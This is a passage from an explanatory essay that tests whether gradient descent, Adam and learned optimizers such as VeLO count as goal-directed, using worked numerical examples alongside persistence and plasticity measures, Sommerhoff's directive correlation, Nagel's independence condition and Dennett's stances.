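N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so if the system moved at random. On an open line R is one half, so P is 1 if every move is toward the goal and 0 if half are.

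Plasticity measures how directly the system reaches the goal from different starting distances. The researcher plots the length of each path to the goal against the starting distance, fits a straight line with slope S, and takes Q = 1/S. A system that always goes straight to the goal has Q = 1.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with a chemical attractant, and on a person who used one fingertip to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The bacteria had a persistence of about 0.04 in most of the channel, but a plasticity of 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the researchers drew the finishing line. The person had higher persistence (0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances) but a plasticity of about 0.18. The set-ups were too different for Lee and McShea to conclude that bacteria are the better navigators, but they take the results as a sign that goal-directedness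 has at least two partly independent components.

P and Q can also differ for gradient descent. On the parabola ½hx² with αh = 1.9, each step multiplies x by −0.9. Every move ends closer to the minimum, so P is 1. But x crosses the minimum at every step, and the whole path is 19 times the starting distance from the minimum, so Q is about 0.05. With αh = 0.1, both scores are 1. In the earlier momentum run from x = 10, with h = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, 12 of the first 20 moves reduce the distance to the minimum, which gives P = 0.2, although the run does settle there.

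Lee and McShea treat a negative persistence score as chance, because they apply their measures only to systems that people already accept as attracted to the goal. But gradient descent with αh = 2.5 moves away from the minimum at every step, so its score of P = −1 is as far from chance as a perfect score. The chance level, R, also changes in high dimensions. In a round bowl with 10,000 parameters, a random step with a length of 2% of the distance to the minimum gets closer only about 16% of the time, because nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum, and a perpendicular step increases the distance. If 90% of an optimizer's steps get closer, P is 0.88 with the correct R, but 0.80 with R = 0.5.

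Path length doesn't show how quickly an optimizer reaches the minimum. Adam goes almost straight to the minimum of the parabola, so its Q is close to 1, but at default settings it takes roughly a thousand steps for each unit of starting distance. Gradient descent with αh = 0.1 takes 44 steps to get from a distance of 1 to within 0.01 of the minimum, and only 22 more if it starts at a distance of 10. A researcher who cares about training time should therefore plot steps as well as distance. Failed runs also matter, but Lee and McShea calculated plasticity only from the bacteria that reached the line, and doing the same for an optimizer would leave out every run that diverged.

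For a real model, nobody knows where the minimum is, and there may be many minima. In practice, a test can instead count a move as good if it lowers the loss, although this would misjudge VeLO.

### New starting points

Gradient descent and Adam already passed this test on the parabola when the feedback experiments moved the start. Learned rules have passed one version of it many times, since researchers nearly always evaluate them on models with fresh random parameters. But random starts are all rather alike, because they are all bad models.

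Metz and colleagues report what happens when VeLO starts from a good one. They split 20,000 steps of training into two VeLO runs on each of 620 tasks, and tried four ways of starting the second run:

- If they let VeLO's step counter run past the end of the planned training, the final loss was the worst in 52% of cases, and in the examples they looked at, the loss tended to drift slowly upwards.
- If they erased VeLO's internal state and started it afresh, the result was the second worst. The loss often jumped and then only partly recovered.
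- If they kept the state and reset the counter, the result was the best of the four in 25% of cases.
- If they kept the state and told VeLO the combined length, the result was the best of the four in 49% of cases.

The loss also jumped immediately when VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained. Metz and colleagues point out that every model in VeLO's meta-training started from random parameters. This failure is strange for a rule that aims at low loss, because a partly trained model is already closer to low loss than a random one. It makes more sense if VeLO's early updates suit the start of an ordinary run, whatever state the model is in.

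The evidence against VeLO is its incomplete recovery. The jump alone would not be enough, because Adam produces one too. If Adam starts afresh at x = 0.0001, its usual first step of 0.001 takes it to −0.0009, where the loss is 81 times higher, but it then settles back to the minimum.

### Noise and a jumping minimum

Training normally computes each gradient on a small random batch of data, so the gradient contains noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, with h = 1 and α = 0.1, gradient descent no longer settles at zero but keeps moving around the minimum at a typical distance of 0.23, with an average loss of 0.026. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the average loss to 0.0025.

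Persistence then depends heavily on the optimizer's distance from the minimum. With R set at one half, P is almost exactly 1 at a distance of 10, about 0.68 at a distance of 1, and about 0.02 at a distance of 0.1. An average over the whole run would mostly reflect how long the run continued after reaching the minimum. Lee and McShea avoid this by calculating persistence separately for bands of distance. Their human subject also did much better within about four grid units of the heat source, where the finger could feel the warmth. Gradient descent does better far from the minimum, because the slope there is large compared with the noise, while near the minimum it is small.

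Meta-training exposed the learned rules to this kind of noise from the beginning. Andrychowicz and colleagues used random batches for their digit classifiers, and VeLO's tasks used them too. Metz and colleagues also modified some of VeLO's training tasks, for example by estimating gradients only in some directions, delaying them or changing the numerical precision. Good results under these conditions are useful for training models, but they are weak evidence of a goal, since meta-training may have fitted a separate response to each kind of disturbance it contained.

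Moving the minimum abruptly is a better test. After an optimizer settles at x = 0, the researcher moves the minimum to x = 1. Gradient descent with α = 0.1 gets within 0.01 of the new minimum in 44 steps. Adam also moves towards it but takes hundreds of steps to cover most of the distance. Lee and McShea's scores assume a stable goal, so the researcher should calculate them separately before and after the jump.

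The timing of the jump should matter for VeLO. Metz and colleagues recorded the size of its updates on three models and found signs that they grow at the start of training and shrink later. Nobody programmed this schedule. If it follows the fraction of training completed, VeLO should recover from a jump early in the run but recover much less from the same jump near the end, when its steps are small. If VeLO instead took larger steps again after a late jump, the loss or the gradients would have influenced its step size more than the fraction of training completed, which would be evidence of persistence.

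### Rescaling the loss

Multiplying a loss by a constant leaves its minimum where it was. It is like giving an error in cents instead of dollars. The gradients change by the same factor, however, and so do gradient descent's steps. With α = 0.1 and h = 1, multiplying the loss by 100 makes αh equal to 10, so each step multiplies x by −9. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 makes the multiplier 0.999. Starting from x = 1, after 100 steps:

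| Loss multiplied by | Gradient descent, α = 0.1 | Adam, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.905 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.90 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10⁹⁵ | 0.90 |

The constant cancels in Adam's updates except for the effect of ε, which changes the steps by only about one part in a million even in the first row. Adam is slow here, getting no further in 100 steps than gradient descent does on the shrunken loss, where it has nearly stopped.

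Under the replay check, passing the rescaling test does not count as persistence. A rule that ignored the rescaling and repeated the updates from the original run would arrive exactly where it did before, so rescaling does not prevent the outcome and is not a disturbance in Tugby's sense. Gradient descent fails because it responds to a change that it should have ignored. Adam passes because its formula removes the change, and the fixed script from the feedback test passes as well. A pass here shows at most Braithwaite's variancy.

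A learned rule has no such guarantee unless its designers build one in, but training can give it some tolerance. *Learning Gradient Descent* used random scaling, which multiplies the parameters inside each training task's loss by random factors. On the parabola, replacing x with 10x makes the curvature 100 times larger, so random factors expose the rule to gradients of many sizes. VeLO's tasks also had very different loss scales, and Metz and colleagues found that its step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors. That shows flexibility, but not how VeLO would behave if the same task's loss were multiplied by 100.

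The division that makes Adam insensitive to rescaling can also move it in the wrong direction. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) built a problem in which x must stay between −1 and 1 and the gradient cycles through C, −1 and −1, where C is a large positive number. If C is 3, the gradients add up to 1 over a cycle, so the average loss is lowest at x = −1 and gradient descent moves there.

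Adam goes to x = +1, the worst point available. In this example it does not average the gradient (β₁ = 0) and averages the squared gradient with a very short memory (β₂ = 0.1 when C is 3). Once the cycle settles, Adam divides the large gradient by a large denominator, because that gradient's square has just entered the average, and moves x by about −1.05 step sizes. The two small gradients move it by +0.76 and +0.97, so each cycle moves x by a total of +0.68 step sizes in the wrong direction.

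With Adam's default memory, the denominator barely changes within a cycle, and Adam goes to the minimum at −1. But Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed setting in the usual range, Adam fails on some problem of this general kind in which the large gradient is rare enough. Adam's steps are persistent in this example, and an observer who knew only the trajectory would conclude that Adam was aiming at high loss.

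### Reversing the gradient

Reversing the sign of every gradient is a harsher test. Gradient descent with αh = 0.1, which already climbed in the earlier example, goes from 1 to about 13,800 in 100 steps. Adam also climbs, from 1 to about 1.10, and it climbs less only because its steps are small.

No amount of meta-training can fully solve this for a gradient-only rule. Compare two runs from the same starting point:

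1. In run A the loss is f, but someone reverses the gradients. At any point x the rule receives −∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient of f.
2. In run B the loss is −f, which is f turned upside down, and the gradients are honest. At x the rule receives the gradient of −f, which is also −∇f(x).

Both runs start at the same x, so the rule gets the same first gradient and makes the same first update. Both runs therefore reach the same second point, where the gradients again agree. This repeats at every step, so the two paths are identical. If the rule lowers f in run A, it raises −f in run B. A gradient-only rule can therefore pass the reversed-sign test on f only by raising the loss on an honest task. The same holds for a rule that makes random choices, since the argument applies to each set of random choices separately.

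A gradient-only rule can still come down under reversed gradients in some cases. One example is gradient descent with an added condition that reverses all later updates if the latest gradient is larger than the one before. On the reversed parabola, x goes from 1 to 1.1, the gradient grows, the rule changes direction, and x continues to 0.99, 0.891 and on towards zero. The addition works because gradients shrink on the way down a parabola. On the loss cos x with unreversed gradients, which has a peak at 0, they grow at first on the way down. Starting at 0.5, the same rule takes one step downhill, reverses, and climbs to the top. A learned rule could acquire similar behavior if all its training tasks resembled parabolas, and it would then pass the reversed-sign test on those tasks for a reason that has little to do with low loss in general.

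A rule that reads the loss, by contrast, receives different inputs in the two runs, the values of f in run A and the values of −f in run B. For a small step, multiplying the gradient by the change in x predicts how much the loss will change. On the reversed parabola, the gradient at x = 1 arrives as −1, so a step to 1.1 should lower the loss by 0.1, but the loss rises by 0.105. Gradient descent would pass if a programmer added a line of code that reverses the updates whenever the predicted and actual changes have opposite signs.

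That line of code would be risky in practice. With correct gradients and αh = 2.5, x jumps from 1 to −1.5, and the loss rises because the step was too long. Reversing the updates would then send x to −5.25. Random batches also make the loss rise by chance. A good response has to distinguish a wrong sign from a step that is too long and from noise.

VeLO could in principle correct for reversed gradients, because it reads the loss and its larger network could rewrite the tiny one to reverse the updates. But it may not have learned to do this in meta-training. A sensible trial would reverse VeLO's gradients, give it the true losses, and repeat each run with nothing reversed. If the loss kept rising, the loss input would not be helping. If VeLO only shrank its steps until the loss stopped rising, it would have limited the damage without correcting the error. VeLO would have corrected the error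 only if the loss came down again. Even that result would need a comparison with the hand-written line of code, which makes the correction on the parabola without any learning.

### Detours

The rat that takes another route has to move away from the food for a while. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj 2023) uses this to distinguish the rat from the marble. If someone puts barriers on the inside of the bowl, the marble gets stuck behind one of them, so Kodaj denies that it is persistent at all. By that standard, gradient descent with small steps isn't persistent either, because it stops at the bottom of the first valley it enters.

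Momentum can carry x uphill and over a low ridge into a deeper valley. But it also carries x uphill when no lower loss lies ahead, as it did when x overshot the minimum of the parabola. A detour test therefore needs a second surface on which the detour doesn't lead to lower loss. Suppose two losses are identical up to the top of a ridge, and only one of them has a deeper valley on the other side. Until it reaches the top, any optimizer gets the same inputs on both surfaces, so it climbs on both or on neither. This is true even of VeLO, which also takes the loss as an input. An optimizer can climb because similar ridges often led to lower loss in training, but it has no information about what lies beyond this one.

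VeLO's loss can rise mid-run and still end low, which is something like a detour. When Metz and colleagues trained two models with VeLO for different numbers of steps, from 1,000 to 10,000, the loss fell sharply just before the end of each run.

A step-size schedule fixed before the run can also raise the loss temporarily and end lower. For example, the loss ½x² + 0.005y² is steep in x and flat in y. The x gradient has noise of standard deviation 1, and the run starts at x = 0 and y = 2, where the loss is 0.020. Gradient descent with α = 0.01 moves so slowly along y that its average loss is still about 0.015 after 2,250 steps. If α is instead 0.1 for the first 2,000 steps and 0.01 for the last 250, the average loss climbs to 0.045 within the first few dozen steps, because the larger steps amplify the noise in x. The larger steps also make faster progress along y, and the average loss falls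 from 0.027 at step 2,000 to 0.003 at the end. But the schedule would stay the same on a loss where the large steps achieved nothing.

So the late drop in VeLO's loss could come from a learned schedule of step sizes. One way to test this is to record VeLO's step sizes during a run and give them to Adam. If Adam's loss then rises and falls in the same way, the detour comes from the schedule. VeLO has also failed to make a detour. Metz and colleagues say it did not escape a local minimum when training the simulated creature that only learned to stand still.

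Detours appear in even simpler hand-written programs. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) rewrote standard sorting algorithms so that each number in a list follows its own local rule for swapping places. They then made some of the numbers defective, so that they would not move. The list sometimes became less sorted for a while before ending up more sorted than before, which the researchers call "delayed gratification". In some of the algorithms this happened more as they added defects, so it was not just a constant level of fluctuation. The researchers see it as a basic form of competence, but for the study of optimizers it is more useful as a warning. A few lines of code with no instruction to take detours can still produce them, so a detour in VeLO needs more support before it counts as evidence of a learned goal.

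### Results

In the table, "derived" results follow from the formulas in the examples above, and "measured" results come from published experiments. "Untested" means that neither the formulas nor the experiments determine the result. The fixed script is the control, and it passes every test in which the original updates would still have worked.

| Change | Gradient descent | Adam | Gradient-only learned rule | VeLO | Fixed script |
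|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New starting point | Pass if αh is below 2 (derived) | Pass, slowly (derived) | Pass from random starts (measured) | Pass from random starts, poor from trained models (measured) | Fail (derived) |
| Noisy or varying gradients | Stays near the minimum (derived) | Fails on the three-step cycle with a short memory (derived) | Pass on small classifiers (measured) | Pass on the 83 small tasks (measured) | Pass (derived) |
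| Loss multiplied by 100 | Fail at α = 0.1, h = 1 (derived) | Pass (derived) | Untested | Untested | Pass (derived) |
| Minimum jumps | Pass if αh is below 2 (derived) | Pass, slowly (derived) | Untested | Untested | Fail (derived) |
| Gradient sign reversed | Fail (derived) | Fail (derived) | Can pass only by climbing on some honest losses (derived) | Untested | Pass (derived) |
| Detour | Stays in its valley with small steps (derived) | Can climb without gain (derived) | Untested | Loss can rise and still end low (measured); cause untested | Pass if the script includes the detour (derived) |

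## Directive correlation: Sommerhoff's stricter test

A marble in a bowl is both persistent and plastic, but it does not seem to have a goal. The other standard example is a pendulum, which, when a gust of wind pushes it aside, swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it hangs straight down again. Bedau contrasts the pendulum with a woodpecker hunting for grubs, and thinks we can easily tell which is goal-directed. It is much harder to explain what makes them different.

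Physics has many such cases. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* describes how Nagel used them against the claim that biology needs its own kind of explanation. Physicists can correctly state classical mechanics in the language of purposes, using principles on which a system minimizes or maximizes some quantity. Their search for stable states also resembles what biologists say about persistence. If settling into a stable state were enough to have a goal, both gradient descent and a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature would have one.

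### The definition

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a more exact relation, directive correlation, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). It connects four things:

- the coenetic variable, an earlier condition that affects both the circumstance and the response
- the environmental circumstance that the system has to deal with
- the system's response
- the focal condition, which is the outcome

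The response is directively correlated with the circumstance if the coenetic variable has a range of possible values for which two things hold:

1. Any change of the coenetic variable within the range changes both the circumstance and the response.
2. Each response leads to the focal condition when it occurs with its own circumstance, and fails to when it occurs with a different one.

Tugby notes that Sommerhoff's definition is counterfactual. It depends on what would have happened if the coenetic variable had been different, so one successful run cannot show that the relation holds.

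A household example from *Final models* (2023) fits the definition well. Good weather and heating both warm a room, and neither causes the other. But someone who wants the room warm but not hot turns the heating on if and only if the weather is bad, so the two become correlated. An observer who saw the heating on during a sunny day would have to reject the idea that this was the person's goal. The coenetic variable could be a cold front, which brings the bad weather and leads the person to turn on the heating.

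*Final models* also considers a person who only wants the room never to be cold. That person could leave the heating on all year, even on sunny days. The room would never be cold, but the response would not vary with the weather, so there would be no directive correlation. An easy enough goal requires no adjustment, which matters when choosing how low a loss counts as success.

### An optimizer with its minimum at c

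In this example, the loss is ½h(x − c)², which has its minimum at c, and every run starts at x = 0. The researcher's choice of task before each run is the coenetic variable. It sets the location of the minimum, c, which is the circumstance. Through the gradients, it also affects how far the optimizer moves in total, which is the response. The focal condition is that x is within 0.01 of c after 60 steps.

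Gradient descent with h = 1 and α = 0.1 leaves 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.0018, of the starting error after 60 steps, so it succeeds for c up to about 5.6 in either direction. A sign rule can stand in for Adam, whose early steps are nearly constant in size. It always moves 0.01 against the sign of the gradient, so it can cover 0.6 in 60 steps. The control is a script that always moves +1.

| c | Gradient descent: movement | Sign rule: movement | Script: movement |
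|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.995 (hit) | −0.60 (miss) | 1 (miss) |
| 0.5 | 0.499 (hit) | 0.50 (hit) | 1 (miss) |
| 1 | 0.998 (hit) | 0.60 (miss) | 1 (hit) |
| 2 | 1.996 (hit) | 0.60 (miss) | 1 (miss) |
| 6 | 5.989 (miss) | 0.60 (miss) | 1 (miss) |

The script hits c = 1 more precisely than gradient descent does, but its movement never varies, so it fails the first condition. Gradient descent meets both conditions within its range. To check the second condition, the researcher can pair the movement from one task with the minimum from another, which is another form of the replay experiment. For example, the movement of 0.998 that works for c = 1 misses c = 2 by about 1. Because of the tolerance, the two values of c must be more than 0.02 apart, or one movement could count as a hit for both.

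The two rules fail in different ways at the edges of their ranges. Beyond 0.61, the sign rule moves by 0.60 no matter how far away the minimum c is. Gradient descent still adjusts its response at c = 6, but it falls short by 0.011.

Sommerhoff's relation is different from statistical correlation. After only ten steps, gradient descent has moved 65% of the way to c for every c, so movement and minimum have a correlation coefficient of exactly 1, yet the rule misses every c above about 0.03. With h = 25, each step multiplies the error by −1.5 and the final movement is about −37 billion times c, so the coefficient is exactly −1. Gradient descent then fails for every starting error above the tolerance and for nearly every smaller one. If it starts 0.001 from the minimum, which is within the tolerance, it ends about 37 million away. The sign rule ignores the size of the gradient, so it behaves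 exactly the same at h = 25 as at h = 1.

But directive correlation does not require continuing feedback. Suppose a rule reads the first gradient, which is −c when h = 1, moves by c in one step and then ignores all further input. It lands on the minimum for every c, so it beats all the other rules on this test. If someone moved the minimum at step two, it would miss. Sommerhoff's test requires a closer match between responses and circumstances than the persistence test does, but it accepts a system that aims only once, like the striking snake.

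### Degrees of directedness

The range of c is a natural measure of how directed a rule is. The script has no range in Sommerhoff's sense, because it succeeds at only one value of c. After 60 steps, the sign rule's range extends to about 0.6 on either side and gradient descent's to about 5.6. Nagel's degrees of persistence and plasticity are based on the same idea.

The figures depend heavily on the length of the run:

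| Steps | Gradient descent: largest c | Sign rule: largest c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 5.6 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 376 | 1.01 |

Neither rule is simply more directed than the other. The sign rule has the wider range up to 33 steps, and gradient descent has the wider range from 34 steps on, because each step adds 0.01 to the sign rule's range but multiplies gradient descent's by about 1.11. The comparison also changes if the researcher varies the curvature h and keeps c fixed. With c = 0.5 and 60 steps, gradient descent succeeds for h between about 0.63 and 19.4, and the sign rule succeeds for every positive h.

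Changes in the curvature h are not really circumstances in Sommerhoff's sense, though. The sign rule doesn't change its movement when h changes, and doesn't need to, just as Adam didn't need to adapt when the loss was rescaled. It is better to treat h as a background condition and report the range of c separately for each h.

Adam at its default step size of 0.001 can move only about 0.06 in 60 steps here, so its range is at most about a tenth of the sign rule's. With α = 0.01 its range would be closer to the sign rule's, but not identical, because Adam's steps vary in size and it can overshoot. A researcher would have to run Adam, or a learned rule, to find its exact range.

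With a real model, a researcher can move the minimum without knowing where it is, for example by renaming the classes in a digit classifier so that every 0 has the label 1, every 1 the label 2 and so on. The choice of labels is the coenetic variable, the resulting loss surface is the circumstance, the total parameter change is the response, and a sufficiently low loss is the focal condition. The researcher trains from the same starting parameters under both sets of labels, then tests each parameter change on the other set. A classifier that is right on 99% of images under one set can be right on at most 1% under the other, because every label has changed.

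Any optimizer that can train the classifier would probably pass, since the renamed task is no harder. Adam and the gradient-only networks of Andrychowicz and colleagues would both show directive correlation. Differences are more likely to appear at the edges of the range, and for a learned rule these may depend on what meta-training contained. VeLO's poor results when it starts from partly trained models may be an example.

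### Nagel's independence condition

The marble also satisfies the two conditions if we take its starting position as the coenetic variable. Changing the starting position changes both the distance to the bottom and how far the marble rolls, and each roll would end at the bottom only from its own starting position. The range is the width of the bowl.

To exclude such cases, Nagel added a condition that Tugby traces to Sommerhoff's work. The variables in the correlation must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the value of one at a given moment must not determine the value of another at that moment. Nagel's example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. When the engine runs too fast, the arms spread and reduce the steam supply. But if someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread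 of the arms, because the two are linked by the connection engineers built and not by a law of nature.

Nobody can disconnect the marble in this way. The two variables that have to match are its displacement from the bottom and the force pushing it back, and the laws of motion fix both together. The same is true of the pendulum. The restoring force on a bob weighing one newton is about 0.17 newtons at an angle of 10 degrees and 0.34 newtons at 20 degrees, and the bob cannot hang at 10 degrees with the force for 20 degrees acting on it. On Nagel's view, the force therefore does not respond to the displacement in the way that the governor's arms respond to the engine.

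Other writers exclude the marble by requiring negative feedback. The philosopher Justin Garson describes both requirements as part of a "mechanistic" turn, in which theorists who had started with behaviour alone began to look inside the system. A governor and an engine are distinct parts that contribute different things, whereas the marble is uniform throughout. Tugby thinks the feedback and independence conditions fit together, because it is hard to find a negative feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent. Momentum may be an exception, with negative feedback but without independent controlling variables.

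### Momentum as a simulated marble

Gradient descent with momentum is, almost literally, a marble with friction. Let a marble of mass m have position x and velocity v on a landscape f. The slope pushes it downhill, and friction of strength γ slows it in proportion to its velocity:

m · dv/dt = −f′(x) − γv
dx/dt = v

A computer cannot follow this motion continuously, so it advances in small time steps of length δ. With gₜ as the slope at the marble's latest position, the equations become:

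vₜ = (1 − γδ/m)vₜ₋₁ − (δ/m)gₜ
xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + δvₜ

Now write u for −(m/δ)v, which is the velocity in different units and with the opposite sign. The two lines turn into the momentum rule:

uₜ = βuₜ₋₁ + gₜ, with β = 1 − γδ/m
xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − αuₜ, with α = δ²/m

So β = 0.9 and α = 0.1 describe a marble of mass 1 with friction of about 0.316 and a time step of about 0.316. Released from rest at x = 10 on the parabola with h = 1, the marble should, by the laws of physics, swing through the minimum to about −6.05. The momentum run in the earlier example reached −6.04. Plain gradient descent corresponds to a marble in thick syrup, where friction is so strong that it stops as soon as the slope stops pushing it.

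The simulated marble is less persistent than a real one in one respect. A real marble with friction settles in a bowl of any steepness, but with these settings the simulated one flies off if h is above 38, because it travels too far in one time step before the slope can push it back. So anyone who denies that the marble is goal-directed can hardly claim that momentum is more goal-directed because it is more persistent.

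Momentum also has a narrower range than gradient descent in the 60-step test. It succeeds only for c up to about 0.26, because x is still oscillating at step 60. Stopping at step 54 widens the range to about 1.8, because x happens to be passing near the minimum then. A better focal condition would require x to stay within 0.01 of c for about another 20 steps, so that merely passing through would not count.

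### Can the update vary independently of the landscape?

Whether momentum satisfies Nagel's condition depends on what the researcher may change. If the rule itself may change, the simulated marble passes, because no law of nature or of mathematics connects a gradient to any particular step. A gradient of 1 leads to a step of 0.1 under gradient descent with α = 0.1, a step of 0.01 under the sign rule, and a step uphill if a programmer flips a sign. The programmer can also disconnect the rule from the gradients, as Nagel disconnects the governor, and send it any numbers. The real marble fails on this reading, because nobody can turn off the force from the slope without turning off gravity.

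If the rule is held fixed, momentum at x = 10 with h = 1, α = 0.1 and no stored velocity can only move to x = 9. The gradient and the stored velocity determine the update, just as the displacement determines the force on the pendulum. The programmer could have written different code, but that then seems irrelevant, since a physicist could likewise imagine different laws of gravity. On this reading, the simulated marble also fails the test.

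Nagel's own example supports the first reading. A connected governor also follows fixed laws, and the engine's speed affects the spread of its arms. Nagel could treat the two as independent only by imagining the governor disconnected, so we should allow the same step for an optimizer. But this makes the condition very easy to meet, because any program that receives gradients from elsewhere can be disconnected from them. It also means that one system can meet the condition while another with practically the same trajectory does not, so we can't apply the condition by watching the marble and the simulation move.

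The result also depends on which variables are tested. A real marble would pass if the variables were position and velocity, which are independent at any moment, since a marble halfway up the side may be rolling up or down at any speed. It fails because Nagel chose the displacement and the restoring force. His choice is reasonable, since those are the quantities that have to match, but the right variables may not be obvious for an unfamiliar system.

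Adam does not correspond to an ordinary marble, because it divides by the size of past gradients. But its formula allows only one update for any given inputs and internal state, as do the frozen weights of a learned rule. Both rules pass Sommerhoff's test if researchers may swap or disconnect the rule, but fail if researchers must hold it fixed. Some learned networks also contain momentum, so they partly simulate a marble.

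Under Nagel's condition, the learned rule is no less independent of its landscapes than Adam is, even though meta-training fitted its weights to a set of tasks. The condition concerns the values of variables at the same moment, not the system's origin. The frozen network can receive gradients from any loss, including one very unlike its training tasks. Users also fit Adam to a task when they tune its step size.

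### Doubts about excluding the marble

Some writers in this tradition counted simple systems as goal-directed. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples, and suspects that they would also have accepted the marble as a weak case. He is cautious about the dispute because the counterexamples rest on intuitions about what "goal-directed" means. Accepting weak cases would let researchers report a range instead of arguing over whether an optimizer is goal-directed, but calling the optimizer goal-directed would then add little to the range.

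Bedau is more critical of Nagel's approach. He examines several attempts to exclude equilibrium cases by the structure of the system, and offers an explanation based on value instead. On this account, the woodpecker's search is goal-directed because finding grubs is good for the woodpecker, whereas a pendulum gains nothing from hanging straight down. This explains our intuition about the two cases better than the independence condition does, but it doesn't much help someone testing an optimizer. Low loss is good for the people who want a working model, and nothing in the behaviour of Adam or a learned rule indicates that it is good for the rule.

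Another worry about Sommerhoff's definition is that it relies on counterfactuals, which the philosopher Lowell Nissen argued can give the wrong answer about whether something has a goal. Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The dog seems to want to get out, because it would leave if the door opened. But as Tugby develops Nissen's point, the dog might feel freezing air from outside and decide to stay, even though its goal until then had been to leave. Ruling this out would require adding "provided its goal does not change", which uses the notion of a goal to define a goal. Tugby also asks what makes the counterfactuals true. If the dog's goal makes them true, they cannot explain what it is to have a goal.

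Optimizers avoid much of this difficulty. Gradient descent would have reached c = 4 if the minimum had been there, because each step multiplies the error by 0.9. That explanation doesn't need a goal. The same multiplier explains why 60 steps are too few for c = 6, which nobody could have predicted from the goal alone. For a learned rule, the frozen weights make the counterfactuals true, but the weights are much harder to interpret than one multiplier.

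## How to score a goal description against a mechanistic one

A system can pass every test described so far and still be easier to predict from its mechanism than from its goal. On the parabola, the description "gradient descent aims at the minimum" predicts roughly where x will end up, while the multiplier 0.9 predicts where x will be at every step. A learned network can't be summarized by a single number like this, so a description of its goal might be more useful for predicting what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of comparison the basis for attributing goals, and AI researchers have since turned it into formulas.

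### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we work from the system's actual state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we assume the system will do what it was built to do, often "without making any examination of the innards" (Dennett, quoted in Lancaster University's lecture notes *Instrumentalism 2*). In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

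To predict a chess computer's move using these stances, one can calculate the currents in its circuits, read its program, or look for a good move. The last, the intentional stance, is by far the easiest but also the least exact. Dennett estimates that it usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves, which leaves about three out of thirty.

Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett explains that this means saying the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett sets a stricter standard, which he illustrates with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to all these episodes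 that is absent from the animal's other behaviour, so "it is looking for food" groups together cases that a mechanistic description would leave separate. A simple thermostat has only one mechanism, which already covers every case.

Dennett's *True Believers* describes two views of belief that bear on what a successful prediction tells us about the system. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. In later work, Dennett looks for a position between the two.

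### When is a pattern real?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black squares. It then added different amounts of random error to the pictures. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions may take fewer bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the best code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits. If 25% are wrong, it needs about 730. At 50% it needs all 900, so describing the squares saves nothing.

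Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits to transmit than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description. The same data can therefore contain several real patterns. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide that only one of them has found the true pattern. Which pattern is more useful depends on how much errors matter and how hard the calculation is.

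His best example for judging goal descriptions is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. Someone who knows the rule and the current grid can predict the next grid perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells, on the order of 10¹³, can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean following trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who knows that it plays chess can look for a good move instead, but may be wrong if the program plays badly or stray cells break the machine. A goal description can therefore be useful even to someone who knows the mechanism, which is important for update rules because their code already determines every step.

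We can score each description by the length of the code it gives for the system's behaviour. If a description gives that behaviour probability p, the best code based on it needs −log₂ p bits, so a better prediction gives a shorter code. Most of the formulas below use the natural logarithm, which measures length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The length in nats, −ln p, is called the negative log likelihood.

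### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) formally compare the physical and intentional stances, leaving out the design stance. They define a device as a function that takes the inputs and outputs so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. They describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and predict its outputs by working out which actions would serve that utility best.

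Nobody knows in advance which device or which goal to try, so each side of the contest averages over many. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outputs, the two averages, or mixtures, are:

M_device = Σ w_d · P(y | x, device d)
M_agent = Σ w_u · P(y | x, goal u)

The weights w are prior probabilities, and on each side they add up to at most 1. Orseau and colleagues give the two sides even odds before seeing any behaviour. The probability that the system is an agent and produces y is then ½M_agent, and the probability that it is a device and produces y is ½M_device. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of both, and the halves cancel:

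P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

Here A and D are the negative log likelihoods of the agent and device mixtures. If they are equal, the probability is one half. Each nat by which one is lower than the other multiplies the odds in favor of that mixture by about 2.7.

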